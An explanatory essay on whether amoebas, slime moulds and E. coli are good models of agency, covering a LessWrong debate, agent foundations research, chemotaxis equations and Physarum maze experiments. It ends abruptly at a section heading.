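# Are amoebas and other simple organisms good models of agency?

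## What the dispute is about

An agent, in the broadest sense, is a system that acts on its surroundings in ways that tend towards some outcomes over others, and agency is whatever makes it one. A person looking for lunch is an agent, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar seems to be one too, or at least behaves much like one. Biologists and philosophers have long argued over how seriously to take the resemblance. More recently, some AI safety researchers have joined the argument, because they want a theory of agents that covers machines as well as animals and must decide which agents to study first.

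The disagreement is plain in a short exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum where many of those researchers publish. On 6 January 2022 a user called Shmi posted *You can't understand human agency without understanding amoeba agency*. Shmi thought the title should be trivially true and wondered why it sounded controversial. The post drew 36 comments, according to the forum's *Agency* topic page, several from people who thought the title was wrong.

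Shmi thought that humans and amoebas differ only in how much agency they have, so research might as well start with the simplest cases. Most of the work on agency that Shmi had come across dealt with humans. People can use introspection to learn about humans but not about any other species. Shmi suspected that introspection misleads, because evolution favours survival, and an accurate view of one's own workings is at best a side effect. AI research could instead begin with simple creatures, and perhaps with non-living systems before those.

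One commenter replied that amoebas are simpler, and therefore easier to study, but also "less agenty" and in some ways less simple *as agents*. The commenter argued that human agency is worth understanding partly because it involves logical inference and learning from things that never happened, and that an amoeba does almost none of either. They compared Shmi's title to the claim that nobody can understand digital addition without understanding Mesopotamian clay accounting tokens.

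The two disagreed less than the title suggests. The commenter objected only to treating amoebas as a compulsory first step, not to studying them. Shmi, when pressed, said that the real subject was the basic building blocks of intelligence, whatever they turn out to be, "starting somewhere around the level of an amoeba". They did not settle whether an amoeba is a simpler model of what humans have or a model of something else, such as a deficient or partial version of it. The commenter called this an open question.

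### Three separate questions

Shmi's title conflates three questions: whether an amoeba is an agent, whether it is a good model of other agents, and whether research should begin with it. Someone can say yes to any one of these and no to the rest, and the evidence that would settle one often has little bearing on the others.

Whether an amoeba is an agent depends heavily on the definition. An amoeba easily meets the broad definition above, and so does a thermostat. On LessWrong's more demanding definition, agency means acting effectively to achieve one's goals, and the more of it a being has, the better an observer can predict its actions from its goals alone. The forum contrasts this with "sphexishness", which means following a fixed routine whether or not it works. Biologists disagree too. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), some reject the word for every organism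 except humans, while others think agency is a fundamental attribute of all life. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha told the magazine that one has to distinguish the claim that organisms really are agents from the claim that they merely act as if they were. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, objected to the word itself because agency is a psychological concept, and it isn't clear how to use it where ideas such as intention and belief don't apply. Some defenders of agency in all organisms claim that neither bodily and developmental mechanisms nor adaptation by natural selection can explain it. In *Biological agency* (2025), DiFrisco and Richard Gawne call this claim theoretically unsound and say that current biology does not support it.

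Even if DiFrisco is right that the word "agent" doesn't apply to amoebas, they could still help researchers understand agents, because a model need not belong to the same class as the thing it models. A model is the system a researcher studies, and its target is the system the researcher hopes to learn about. A crash-test dummy isn't a person, but it is a good model of a passenger for studying how far a neck will bend, though not for studying whether passengers fasten their seat belts. Whether an amoeba is a good model likewise depends on the target and the feature of interest. The target might be a human being, an advanced AI system or agents in general, and the feature might be anything from steering towards food to planning a career. An amoeba could even be informative because it falls short of full agency. Another participant in the 2022 exchange suggested that knowing exactly why amoebas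 aren't intelligent agents would identify something that humans have and amoebas lack.

An amoeba could also be an agent but a poor model of agency, if it works in ways so peculiar to it that nothing learned from it applies elsewhere. One commenter argued roughly this about thermometers, allowing that a thermometer might have real agency but doubting that studying one would help anyone understand an amoeba, or that studying an amoeba would help anyone understand humans, because the three are built too differently.

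Choosing where research should begin means deciding how to spend limited effort, so amoebas have to be compared with the alternatives. A rather bad model may be worth starting with if everything else is too hard, while a fairly good one is a poor starting point if a better one is available. Shmi's title makes a much stronger claim than "amoebas are a sensible place to start", since it says that human agency *can't* be understood without them. A commenter pointed out that the people who know most about human intelligence may never have studied an amoeba. Shmi asked whether those people understand how neurons work, or whether they study the mind at some other level, such as behaviour. The question is fair, but in asking it Shmi concedes that there is more than one level at which to work. That makes "can't" hard to defend, though it doesn't undermine the weaker claim about where to start.

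### Agent foundations and its two directions

The exchange took place among people familiar with agent foundations, a research programme that seeks a general mathematical account of agents, largely for the sake of AI safety. *We are confused about agency*, an essay by a participant in the field, says the programme grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Members of the programme often say that "we are confused about agency", usually as a reason to delay building more powerful AI until certain mathematical work is done.

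*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the subject for mathematicians, explains that how safe an AI agent is depends on its goals and beliefs. A satisfactory theory would define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure them in a given system, or to establish that the system has none. People manage without such definitions in everyday talk, as when an AI agent books the wrong flight and its operator asks what it was *trying* to do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this habit of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires the intentional stance. It often works, but it leaves open what a goal is.

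Economics and game theory offer one precise answer, built on the utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She assigns 10 to a dry day without an umbrella, 8 to a dry day with one, 7 to a wet day with one and 0 to getting soaked. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has an expected value of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.7, so she takes it. At a 10% chance of rain, the values are 9 and 7.9, so she leaves it. She needn't have these numbers in her head, as long as she chooses as she would if she were seeking the highest expected value. An agent on this account also updates its beliefs on new evidence using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.

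To work out expected values, the agent has to know what its actions would lead to, so it needs a world model. A world model is an internal structure that a system can use to predict what its surroundings will do, including in response to its own actions. A satellite navigation device has a simple one, because it can use its map and traffic data to estimate when the driver would arrive by the motorway or by the back roads before she takes either.

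Much of agent foundations starts from idealised agents that have all this to perfection, and works down towards realistic ones. These idealised agents are mathematical definitions, with unlimited or implausibly large computing power. The best known is AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every environment a computer program could produce, weighs them by probability, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. After each action it receives an observation and a reward from the environment, which it adds to its record of everything that has happened so far. Under some assumptions AIXI provably does reasonably well in every computable environment, but no computer could run it, even with unlimited time. Work in this tradition also produced the logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute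 them, and improves those probabilities as it computes for longer. A computer could run one in principle, though only with an impractically large amount of computing power, so it is somewhat more realistic than AIXI.

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski compare AIXI to a boy called Alexei who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his mind. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. A real agent, whom they call Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't carry a complete model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so parts of her can change or break. Garrabrant and Demski say they feel they really understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy equally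 well. The downward direction of research is an attempt to get from the first understanding to the second.

Work in the upward direction starts with real systems that are small and already inside the world. John Wentworth, a prominent writer on LessWrong, proposed studying real-world agents as a research strategy there in October 2019. A short proposal, *"Bottom-up" agent foundations*, suggests building mathematical models of viruses, then cells, then multicellular organisms, then perhaps societies, and trying to extend the resulting theory to very powerful agents, though its author expects that much of the theory would not carry over to AI.

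Near the bottom of that ladder, the central idea is likely to be feedback control, which means measuring the gap between some quantity and a set value and acting to shrink it. A room thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warm enough. The thermostat does not need to predict anything to do this. Its designer had a model of how radiators warm rooms, and participants in the 2022 exchange argued over whether the thermostat itself contains one, implicit in the way its parts are connected.

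By the time of Shmi's post, some people in the field thought that work starting from idealised agents had slowed. One commenter, who agreed with Shmi that simple agents were a blind spot, thought this work had somewhat stalled and that researchers at MIRI and elsewhere were already drifting towards "the amoeba side of things". But the commenter also warned that researchers who have no idea which features of an amoeba matter will mostly learn irrelevant facts about amoebas.

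The two directions may not meet. *We are confused about agency* argues that maximising expected utility describes ideal agents well, but expresses doubt that any comparably elegant theory exists for agents with limited computing power. Limited agents may be more like living things, which share some general principles and constraints but rely on a great variety of mechanisms. A critic replied that a proper theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited ones as the limits are relaxed, much as new theories in physics reproduce the old ones where the old ones worked. The author answered that this describes what a clean theory would have to look like, but gives no reason to believe one exists. That seems right, and it matters a good deal for amoebas. A cell is a place to look for a common theory of limited agents if there is one, but if there isn't, understanding one cell thoroughly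 may not tell us much about other agents.

### The organisms

"Amoeba" is a loose term for a cell that moves by pushing out part of its body and flowing after it. Such cells occur in several unrelated branches of life. The amoeba of school textbooks is *Amoeba proteus*, a single cell that lives in fresh water and catches its prey by flowing around it. It can reach half a millimetre or more, which is very large for a cell and just visible to the naked eye.

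*Dictyostelium discoideum* is a much smaller amoeba, around a hundredth of a millimetre across, that lives in soil and eats bacteria. Biologists have studied it far more closely than *Amoeba proteus*, partly because of what it does when food runs out. Thousands of cells crawl together into a single body, which moves off like a tiny slug and then grows into a stalk topped with spores. It is therefore commonly called a "cellular slime mould", although it isn't a mould.

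*Physarum polycephalum* is a different kind of slime mould, and it causes some confusion because many of the best-known experiments on "intelligent amoebas" used it. In the form used in those experiments, *Physarum* is one giant cell with many nuclei, a yellow network of veins that can spread over an area larger than a dinner plate. There is some basis for calling it an amoeba, since it belongs to the same broad group as the other two and spends part of its life as small separate amoebae. But a network that covers a dish, with different parts touching different things at once, is very different from a tiny amoeba crawling about in a pond, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

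The bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) is not an amoeba, but it belongs in the discussion because biologists can explain how it steers in more detail than they can for almost any other cell. It is a rod about two thousandths of a millimetre long, has no nucleus, and swims by rotating thin filaments attached to its surface.

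## How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* cannot steer. Its filaments either push it forward in a roughly straight line, called a run, or make it tumble on the spot, after which it sets off in a more or less random direction. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) found that a typical cell ran about nine-tenths of the time, covering a little over 20 micrometres, or about ten body lengths, a second. Even during a run, collisions with water molecules gradually turn it off course.

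The cell finds food by changing how often it tumbles. While the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate is rising, it tumbles less, so runs that happen to head towards the source last longer. While the concentration is falling, it tumbles sooner. Over many runs the cell drifts towards the source, although it never picks a direction. This is called chemotaxis, movement guided by differences in the concentration of a chemical. In the gentle gradients that Mattingly and colleagues set up, cells moved towards the attractant at only a few per cent of their swimming speed.

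To do this, the cell has to compare the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago, so it needs a sensor and some kind of memory.

### Receptors, a kinase and a memory

The sensors are receptor proteins that span the inner of the cell's two membranes. Attractant molecules bind to the part that faces outwards, and the part inside the cell holds CheA, a kinase, which is an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. In *A modular gradient-sensing network for chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, Shimizu, Tu and Berg (2010) describe the steps that follow. CheA passes phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then binds to the motors that turn the filaments and makes the cell more likely to tumble. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate from CheY, so the signal fades quickly once CheA stops adding it. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less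 active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell keeps running. All of this takes well under a second.

With only this fast pathway, a cell that had reached a rich patch would keep running whichever way it was pointing. A slower process prevents that. An enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups (each a carbon atom with three hydrogens) to the receptors, and another, CheB, removes them. The aspartate receptor has four sites for them. Methyl groups make CheA more active, so they offset the effect of the attractant. CheA activates CheB, so methyl groups are removed when CheA's activity is high and build up when it is low. Even if the attractant stays, CheA's activity returns to its resting level in about ten seconds, which biologists call adaptation. Because methylation lags behind the concentration, it also serves as the cell's memory of what the concentration was a little earlier.

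### The loop in numbers

Two short equations capture the logic of this, though they leave out most of the chemistry. Let *s* be the natural logarithm of the attractant concentration, *m* the level of methylation and *a* the activity of the kinase:

*a* = *m* − *s*

d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*)

The first equation describes the fast pathway, in which attractant lowers activity and methylation raises it. The second describes adaptation, in which methylation rises when activity is below its resting level *a*₀ and falls when activity is above it, at a speed set by *k*. The logarithm is there because real cells respond to percentage changes in attractant over a wide range, so going from 100 units to 101 has the same effect as going from 1 to 1.01.

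Suppose *a*₀ = 0.5 and *k* = 0.1 per second, and the concentration suddenly jumps by 20% and stays there. The logarithm of 1.2 is about 0.18, so activity drops at once from 0.5 to 0.32. Methylation then slowly rises, bringing activity back to 0.43 after ten seconds and 0.49 after thirty. By then the cell has almost stopped responding to the extra attractant, although the concentration is still 20% higher than before.

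Now suppose instead that *s* rises at a steady rate *r*. Activity changes at the rate d*m*/d*t* − d*s*/d*t*, which is *k*(*a*₀ − *a*) − *r*. It stops changing when these two terms balance, at

*a* = *a*₀ − *r*/*k*

The level at which activity settles depends only on the concentration's relative rate of change, *r*, and not on the concentration itself. If *r* is 0.01 per second, so that the concentration grows by about 1% each second, activity settles at 0.5 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.4 and the cell tumbles less. If the concentration shrinks by 1% a second, activity settles at 0.6 and the cell tumbles more.

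Settling takes ten seconds or more, though, and a run lasts only about one. In a one-second run up the same gradient, activity falls by only about 0.01. A swimming cell rarely encounters the long, steady ramp that would produce 0.4. In a swimming cell, the equations describe a comparison with the recent past. Solving the second equation shows that *m* equals *a*₀ plus a running average of *s*, in which values from more than about ten seconds ago count for little. Activity falls below its resting level whenever the concentration is higher than that average. In real cells, the receptors also work in dense clusters that amplify small changes, which the simplified model ignores.

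Shimizu and colleagues tested the long ramp on real cells. They exposed them to a close chemical relative of aspartate at a concentration that rose or fell by a fixed percentage each second, and tracked the kinase through fluorescent tags on CheY and CheZ. As in the example, activity settled at a constant level that depended on the steepness of the ramp. Resting activity was about a third, compared with a half in the example, and a rise of 0.1% a second lowered it by roughly 0.03, compared with 0.01. The relationship between steepness and activity was linear only for gentle ramps, and the response levelled off on steeper ones. The simplified model leaves out this levelling off, so it gives an impossible negative activity once the concentration rises by more than about 5% a second.

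The two equations simplify a model from *Modeling the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia Coli to Time-Varying Stimuli* (Tu, Shimizu and Berg, 2008). The full model also accounts for measured responses to oscillating stimuli and sudden pulses. *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* (Jiang, Ouyang and Tu, 2010) simulated cells in gradients of different steepness. The cells' climbing speed rose in proportion to the gradient of *s*, then levelled off at a point that depended on how fast they adapted.

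### Adaptation without fine tuning

Early theories of adaptation required the rates of the enzymes to match precisely. This is implausible in a bacterium, because a cell has so few copies of some of these proteins, including CheR, that their numbers vary considerably from cell to cell by chance. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a model that doesn't require precise matching. In their model, CheR always adds methyl groups at its maximum rate, and CheB removes them only from active receptors. The net rate of methylation then depends only on receptor activity, and is zero at exactly one level of activity. The system has to return to that level whatever the concentration outside the cell.

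The simplified model has the same property. Methylation stops changing only when *a* = *a*₀. Doubling *k* makes the cell recover twice as fast, but *a* still returns to *a*₀.

Barkai and Leibler tested the idea on thousands of variants of a fuller computer model. When they randomly raised or lowered every rate and concentration by a factor of two, more than 80% of the variants still came within 15% of perfect adaptation, though adaptation time and resting activity varied widely. They concluded that particular properties of a network are robust, not the network as a whole. In 1999 Alon, Surette and colleagues checked this in living cells by changing the amounts of the proteins involved. Resting behaviour and adaptation time changed considerably, but the precision of adaptation did not.

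Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, recognised this arrangement as integral control, which engineers use routinely. A heater whose output is proportional to the gap between the room's temperature and 20 degrees leaves the room slightly too cold on a cold day, because it would switch off if the gap closed completely. An integral controller instead adds up the gap over time, so it keeps raising the heater's output while the room is too cold and holds that output steady once the gap is gone. In the cell, methylation does this adding up. Yi and colleagues showed that integral control was already built into Barkai and Leibler's model, and argued that robust perfect adaptation needs it in some form.

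If they are right, an outside observer can learn something about a cell's insides from its behaviour alone. Agent foundations researchers would like to have results of this kind about agents in general. Whether such a controller must also contain a model of what it is correcting for is a separate question with its own theorems. Real bacteria do not always adapt perfectly, however. *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* (Wong-Ng, Melbinger and colleagues, 2016) points out that *E. coli* adapts precisely to aspartate but not to another amino acid, serine, even though both signals pass through the same pathway.

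### How much information the cell gets

The equations above contain no noise, but a real cell has a lot of it. Attractant molecules arrive at the receptors at random, and the kinase's activity fluctuates even when nothing outside changes. Mattingly and colleagues measured how much a cell learns about its surroundings in these conditions and how well it uses what it learns. They measured the information in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether the cell is heading up or down the gradient.

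The researchers first derived an upper limit on how fast any swimmer that runs and tumbles can climb a chemical gradient, given the number of bits it receives each second. The limit is proportional to the square root of the information rate, so a hundredfold drop in information reduces the maximum speed only tenfold. To find the information rate for *E. coli*, they tracked swimming cells to see what changes in concentration the cells' own movement would expose them to. They stuck other cells to glass, gave them small doses of attractant, and recorded how strongly the kinase responded and how much its activity fluctuated without any stimulus.

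In shallow gradients the cells gained only about 0.01 bits per second. At that rate a cell needs over a minute and a half to collect one bit, but it starts a new run roughly every second, so on any given run it has very little information about which direction is better. That is still enough for it to climb the gradient at up to about 6% of its swimming speed. The cells' measured climbing speed was 66% of that limit, give or take 5 percentage points.

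The figure of 66% measures how well the cell uses the information its kinase picks up, but not how much the kinase misses. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell showed that the random arrival of molecules limits the accuracy of any chemical sensor. They argued that bacteria come close to this limit, based on a calculation of what a cell could do in principle. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found that *E. coli* does not come close. They calculated how much useful information an ideal sensor could extract from the arriving molecules, then measured real cells at three background concentrations of aspartate. In very shallow gradients the cells captured at most about 1.4% of that information. In the steepest gradient they considered, the figure rose to about 10%, but mainly because the ideal sensor had little left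 to gain. Noise inside the cell accounts for the shortfall.

Nobody knows why the cell does so poorly, but Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons. The cell has to work over a huge range of concentrations and sense many different chemicals with the same cluster of receptors. Better sensing might take more energy than the cell gains from it. Laboratory strains may have adapted to steep gradients, where a crude sensor is good enough. Finding individual cells or mutants that sense much better than the rest would rule out the idea that the machinery cannot do better.

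These results bear on whether to study agency by starting from idealised agents or from real ones. Anyone who assumed ideal sensing would have overestimated this cell's information rate, possibly by a factor of a hundred or more. But without the ideal as a comparison, we couldn't tell how good 0.01 bits per second is.

### Three descriptions of one cell

The loop in the worked example describes the cell as a feedback controller, like a thermostat, with the resting level of activity as its set point. This description is the closest to the chemistry, so it is the best one for predicting the effects of changing the chemistry. It predicts that changing the amount of a protein alters the speed of adaptation but not its precision, which Alon and colleagues confirmed. It also covers stimuli that wild bacteria are unlikely to meet. Shimizu and colleagues used it to analyse slow, regular oscillations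 of attractant, and found that at 22°C the pathway tracks the rate of change properly only for oscillations slower than about one every three minutes. But the description doesn't include directions or food, and the controller works the same way in a cell glued to a microscope slide.

A second description treats the cell as an estimator, a system that uses noisy evidence to work out something it can't observe. Here, the cell estimates whether it is swimming up the gradient or down it. Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, imagined a cell that swims along a line and reverses direction at random, and worked out how an ideal Bayesian would update the probability that the cell is heading down. New readings raise or lower this probability, and between readings it moves back towards a prior value because the cell may have turned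 round.

When Nakamura and Kobayashi rewrote this in terms of log odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities), the equations had the same form as the standard biochemical model. Kinase activity corresponds to the probability of heading down the gradient, and methylation to the term that predicts turns. On this reading, an activity of 0.4 represents a 40% chance that the cell is going the wrong way.

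Under the control description, someone has to measure how strongly methylation responds to each level of activity. The estimator predicts the shape of that curve. It should be gentle in the middle and very steep as activity nears its maximum, because a cell that is almost certain should give up its certainty quickly once it may have turned. Shimizu and colleagues had already measured the curve, and the prediction fits it well with two adjustable numbers. One of those numbers should equal the rate at which the cell changes direction, but its fitted value is between nine and thirty times lower than the rates biologists observe. Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that cells may tumble less in the wild than in the laboratory, that one of the biochemical measurements they used may be wrong, or that evolution has optimised the network's structure but not its settings. So far, the evidence supports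 the predicted structure much better than the predicted numbers.

The first two descriptions are closely related. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* (Andrews, Yi and Iglesias, 2006) had already shown that an integral feedback loop measures a rate of change and smooths out rapid noise at the same time. But unlike an estimator, a bacterium also acts on its estimate.

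The third description therefore makes the cell a maximiser of expected utility. In *Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis* (2021), Nakamura and Kobayashi defined the cell's utility as the distance it travels up the gradient, with distance gained sooner counting for more, minus a penalty for controlling its tumbles. The penalty grows as the pattern of tumbling departs from a constant random rate. They then looked for the best of all possible strategies, including ones that use the entire history of the cell's readings. The best strategy combines an estimator much like the one above with a rule that sets the rate of tumbling from the estimator's current probability alone.

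Only this description predicts how the tumbling rule should change with the cell's circumstances. If control takes few resources, the rule should be nearly a switch, with the cell tumbling hard as soon as it is probably going the wrong way. If the distant future matters more, control should be gentler. Noisier sensing should leave the rule almost unchanged, because the noise already moves the probabilities closer to a half. In principle, biologists could infer the resources control takes from the steepness of a real cell's rule.

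Nakamura and Kobayashi also report a more natural fit to the measured methylation curve than the estimator alone gave, because the control rule makes the curve lopsided, like the real one. But their formula still makes activity settle at one half, while Shimizu and colleagues measured about a third. The model also confines the cell to a line and makes tumbles instantaneous, so it can't yet predict the motor behaviour that biologists measure directly. Nakamura and Kobayashi chose the utility function themselves, and a good fit does not reveal which goal the cell has, because Celani and Vergassola (2010), in *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response*, recover the observed response from a different goal, maximizing the intake the cell is guaranteed even in the worst environment.

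### Wentworth's puzzle

John Wentworth came to the subject of agency partly through *E. coli*. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, he says that biologists always describe the bacterium as gathering information, keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions to achieve good things. Yet the models they write down are simple dynamical systems, rules for how a few quantities change over time, with an occasional feedback loop. Nobody has a method for starting from those rules and recovering the goals and the world model. (Wentworth's sketch of the chemistry puts phosphate groups on the receptors where the methyl groups belong, but the puzzle doesn't depend on it.)

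The worked example shows what he means. The nearest thing to a goal is *a*₀, the level that activity returns to. But *a*₀ is a resting level for an enzyme, and a cell returns to it just as well by sitting in plain water as by finding sugar. While a cell is moving towards food, its activity is mostly below *a*₀. So the value that the loop restores is not the outcome that the cell's behaviour tends towards. The nearest thing to a world model is *m*, which in these equations is only a running average of past concentrations.

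Nakamura and Kobayashi seem to offer the missing translation, since they match kinase activity to a belief and methylation to a prediction. But they started by assuming an agent, specified what was hidden from it and what it valued, derived its equations and found that the chemistry looked similar. Wentworth wants to go the other way, starting with the chemistry, or with the inside of a neural network, and finding out what the system models and what it pursues without guessing beforehand. A match between equations also doesn't establish that the cell itself uses kinase activity as a belief. The journal version of *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* says that activity depends on past signals but is "not necessarily the cell's representation of them".

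Wentworth is confident that a translation exists. *E. coli* has some 4,400 genes, far too many to follow one by one, yet biologists can reason about the cell by thinking of it as an agent. He argues that this intuition must come from somewhere, and that whatever people can understand intuitively they can also understand mathematically. He may be right, but the mathematics need not describe the inside of the cell. Talk of what a bacterium is trying to do might work so well because natural selection has removed the bacteria that did anything else. The goal would then be a fact about the cell's ancestors and their surroundings, and nobody could find it by studying the equations for *a* and *m*.

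## What amoebas and slime moulds have been shown to do

*E. coli* steers only by changing how often it tumbles. The slime mould *Physarum* behaves in more varied ways. It finds short routes through mazes, slows down when a spell of cold air is due, and crawls onto brightly lit food if the food is rich enough. Biologists tend to describe these behaviours in words from animal psychology, such as "memory" and "decision". The words may fit, but the processes that produce the behaviours are often simpler than the words suggest.

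In *Thoughts from the forest floor* (2023), Chris Reid, a biologist who ran several of the experiments, traces most of the behaviour to one physical mechanism. Every part of the cell contracts and relaxes rhythmically, which pushes the cell's contents back and forth through its veins every few minutes. Near food, the contractions speed up and the cell softens, so material flows towards the food. Light and certain salts stiffen the cell instead. Neighbouring parts synchronise their contractions, so a change at one edge spreads to the rest of the cell.

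### The shortest way through a maze

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let *Physarum* spread through a small maze until a single cell filled every passage, with food in two places. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and then from the longer routes, until one tube remained along the shortest path between the two food sources. The researchers wrote in *Nature* that "cellular materials can show a primitive intelligence", and a long series of slime mould experiments followed.

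The cell already occupied every route through, so it didn't have to search for one. It had to eliminate the extra routes, which the flow inside it can do. *PhysarumSpreader*, a paper on an algorithm inspired by the organism, describes a feedback in which a shorter tube carries more flow, the flow widens the tube, and the wider tube carries even more.

Nakagaki's group turned this into a mathematical model. Each tube has a length *L* and a conductance *D*, which is larger for wider tubes. The flow *Q* through a tube equals *D*/*L* times the difference in pressure between its ends. The tube then widens or shrinks according to

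d*D*/d*t* = |*Q*| − *D*

so it grows if the flow exceeds its present conductance and withers if the flow falls short. The bars mean that the direction of flow doesn't matter.

Suppose two routes of length *L* = 1 and 2 join the food sources, a total flow of 1 passes between them, and each route starts with a conductance *D* of 1/2. The pressure difference is the same across both routes, so the flow divides in proportion to *D*/*L*, which is 1/2 for the short route and 1/4 for the long one. The short route therefore carries 2/3 of the flow. For simplicity, assume that each conductance changes at once, rather than gradually, to equal the flow through its route. The new values of *D*/*L* are 2/3 and 1/6, so the short route now carries 4/5 of the flow, and one step later 8/9. The ratio of the short route's conductance to the long one's doubles at every step, and after ten steps the short route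 has more than 99.9% of the total conductance.

Each stretch of tube responds only to the flow through itself, and no part of the organism compares the routes. Pressure links the two routes. As the short route widens, the pressure drops, leaving too little flow to maintain the long one.

The jumps are a convenience, and the long route dies without them too. Dividing the equation by *D* shows that a tube's conductance grows at a proportional rate of *p*/*L* − 1, where *p* is the shared pressure difference. Multiplying by *L* gives *p* − *L*. Subtracting the long route's version from the short route's makes *p* cancel, so the quantity

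*L*₁ ln *D*₁ − *L*₂ ln *D*₂

rises at the constant rate *L*₂ − *L*₁, which is 1 in the example. It rises for ever. But *D*₁ cannot, because adding the two equations shows that the total conductance settles at 1. So *D*₂ has to shrink towards zero. Vincenzo Bonifaci, Kurt Mehlhorn and Girish Varma proved the general result in *Physarum can compute shortest paths* (2012). On any network that joins two food sources, whatever widths the tubes start with, the model ends up with all its conductance on the shortest path.

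The proof applies to the equation, and real slime moulds do worse. Nakagaki's labyrinth had only four solutions. Reid and Madeleine Beekman later used a maze based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with more than 32,000 paths. *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks* describes a cell that reduced itself to the shortest path through this maze within 12 hours, but according to Reid this happened only occasionally, and the cells often settled on a longer path. The model suggests a possible reason. If one route is only 1% longer than another, the ratio between them grows by 1% a step and takes about 70 steps to double. In a maze with thousands of nearly equal routes, a living cell may well stop adjusting before the shortest one dominates. In *An Improved Physarum polycephalum Algorithm for the Shortest Path Problem*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) likewise complain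 that many algorithms copied from the organism converge slowly, and they call its ability to find shortest paths "alleged".

After the cells had solved the maze, Reid and Beekman altered it, and the cells did better. Many withdrew completely, flowed in again and rebuilt their tubes, and this time they always found a path of minimal length. Reid suggests that an aversion to their own old slime may have guided them.

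When Mori and Koaze offered *Physarum* a short and a long way round a circular arena, it chose the short way just as consistently in a large arena as in a small one. It seemed to respond to the ratio of the lengths, as people and birds do when they judge many kinds of magnitude, a pattern called Weber's law. The flow model also accounts for this finding, without assuming that the organism perceives either length. In the worked example, too, only the ratio matters, so routes of length 10 and 20 would give exactly the same sequence of shares.

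A slime mould can solve some mazes without relying on its tubes. Andrew Adamatzky put food at the centre of a circular labyrinth whose walls cut through the agar jelly on the floor. The smell of the food could spread only along the channels, so its gradient marked the shortest path, and the slime mould followed it.

### Tokyo

In 2010 Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and colleagues gave *Physarum* a plate shaped like the Tokyo area, with food where the railway stations are. Over about 26 hours the cell spread out and then pruned itself to a network of tubes. The networks that formed were comparable to the actual railway in total length, in how efficiently they connected the stations, and in how well they would stay connected if a link broke.

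A cell that kept only the shortest path would do badly at this last task, since one cut would split it in two. Living networks usually have some spare links, and Tero and colleagues built a model with adjustable settings that trade efficiency against fault tolerance. The result impressed engineers because a good network emerged from local rules without central control. It is weaker evidence that the organism solves a planning problem, because the experimenters chose where to put the food and the slime mould did what it does on a forest floor, where it also has to stay connected to several food sources at once.

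### Cells that change their surroundings

In 2020 Luke Tweedy, Robert Insall and colleagues showed that *Dictyostelium* amoebae can get through a maze by breaking down the chemical that attracts them. The amoebae are far too small to fill a maze and then withdraw from the parts they don't need.

A cell that breaks down the attractant around it can create a gradient even where the attractant was equally concentrated everywhere. Soon there is more attractant ahead of the cell than behind it, and the cell moves up the gradient. At a fork, attractant diffuses towards it from both branches. The supply in a dead end soon runs out, while a branch leading to a large reservoir keeps refilling. The gradient then points along the open branch, so the cell can turn the right way without having explored either. Tweedy and colleagues found that success depended on how fast the attractant diffused, how fast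 the cells crawled and how complicated the route was. By choosing these conditions well, they could predict which branch cells would take, and some combinations reliably sent cells the wrong way.

With only chemotaxis and an enzyme, the cell gets information about places it has never been, whereas a passive sensor in the same spot would have detected nothing useful.

*Physarum* also leaves a trail of slime wherever it crawls and usually avoids slime it meets later. In 2012, Reid and colleagues tested whether the trail helps it navigate. They put food beyond a U-shaped barrier, so that a cell heading straight for the food got trapped inside it. On clean agar, the cells' own trails kept them from covering the same ground again. These cells got out far more efficiently than cells on agar already coated with slime, where a new trail made no difference.

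Reid calls this an external spatial memory, defining memory as any means of storing and retrieving information. It is very limited, since the trail records where a cell has been and the cell usually responds by going elsewhere, though a strong enough food signal can override this response. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues later found that trails helped in open mazes and in simple ones with two decision points, but not in a maze with three decision points and long dead ends. A cell that had gone down a dead end there needed to retrace its path, but its own slime discouraged it from doing so, whereas a person who had marked her route with chalk could walk back past the marks.

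*Physarum* stores some information inside its body as well. Mirna Kramar and Karen Alim found that tubes near a meal thicken, apparently because the cell releases a substance there that softens them and spreads with the flow. The tubes stay thicker afterwards and affect how the cell responds to the next meal from that direction.

### Slowing down on schedule

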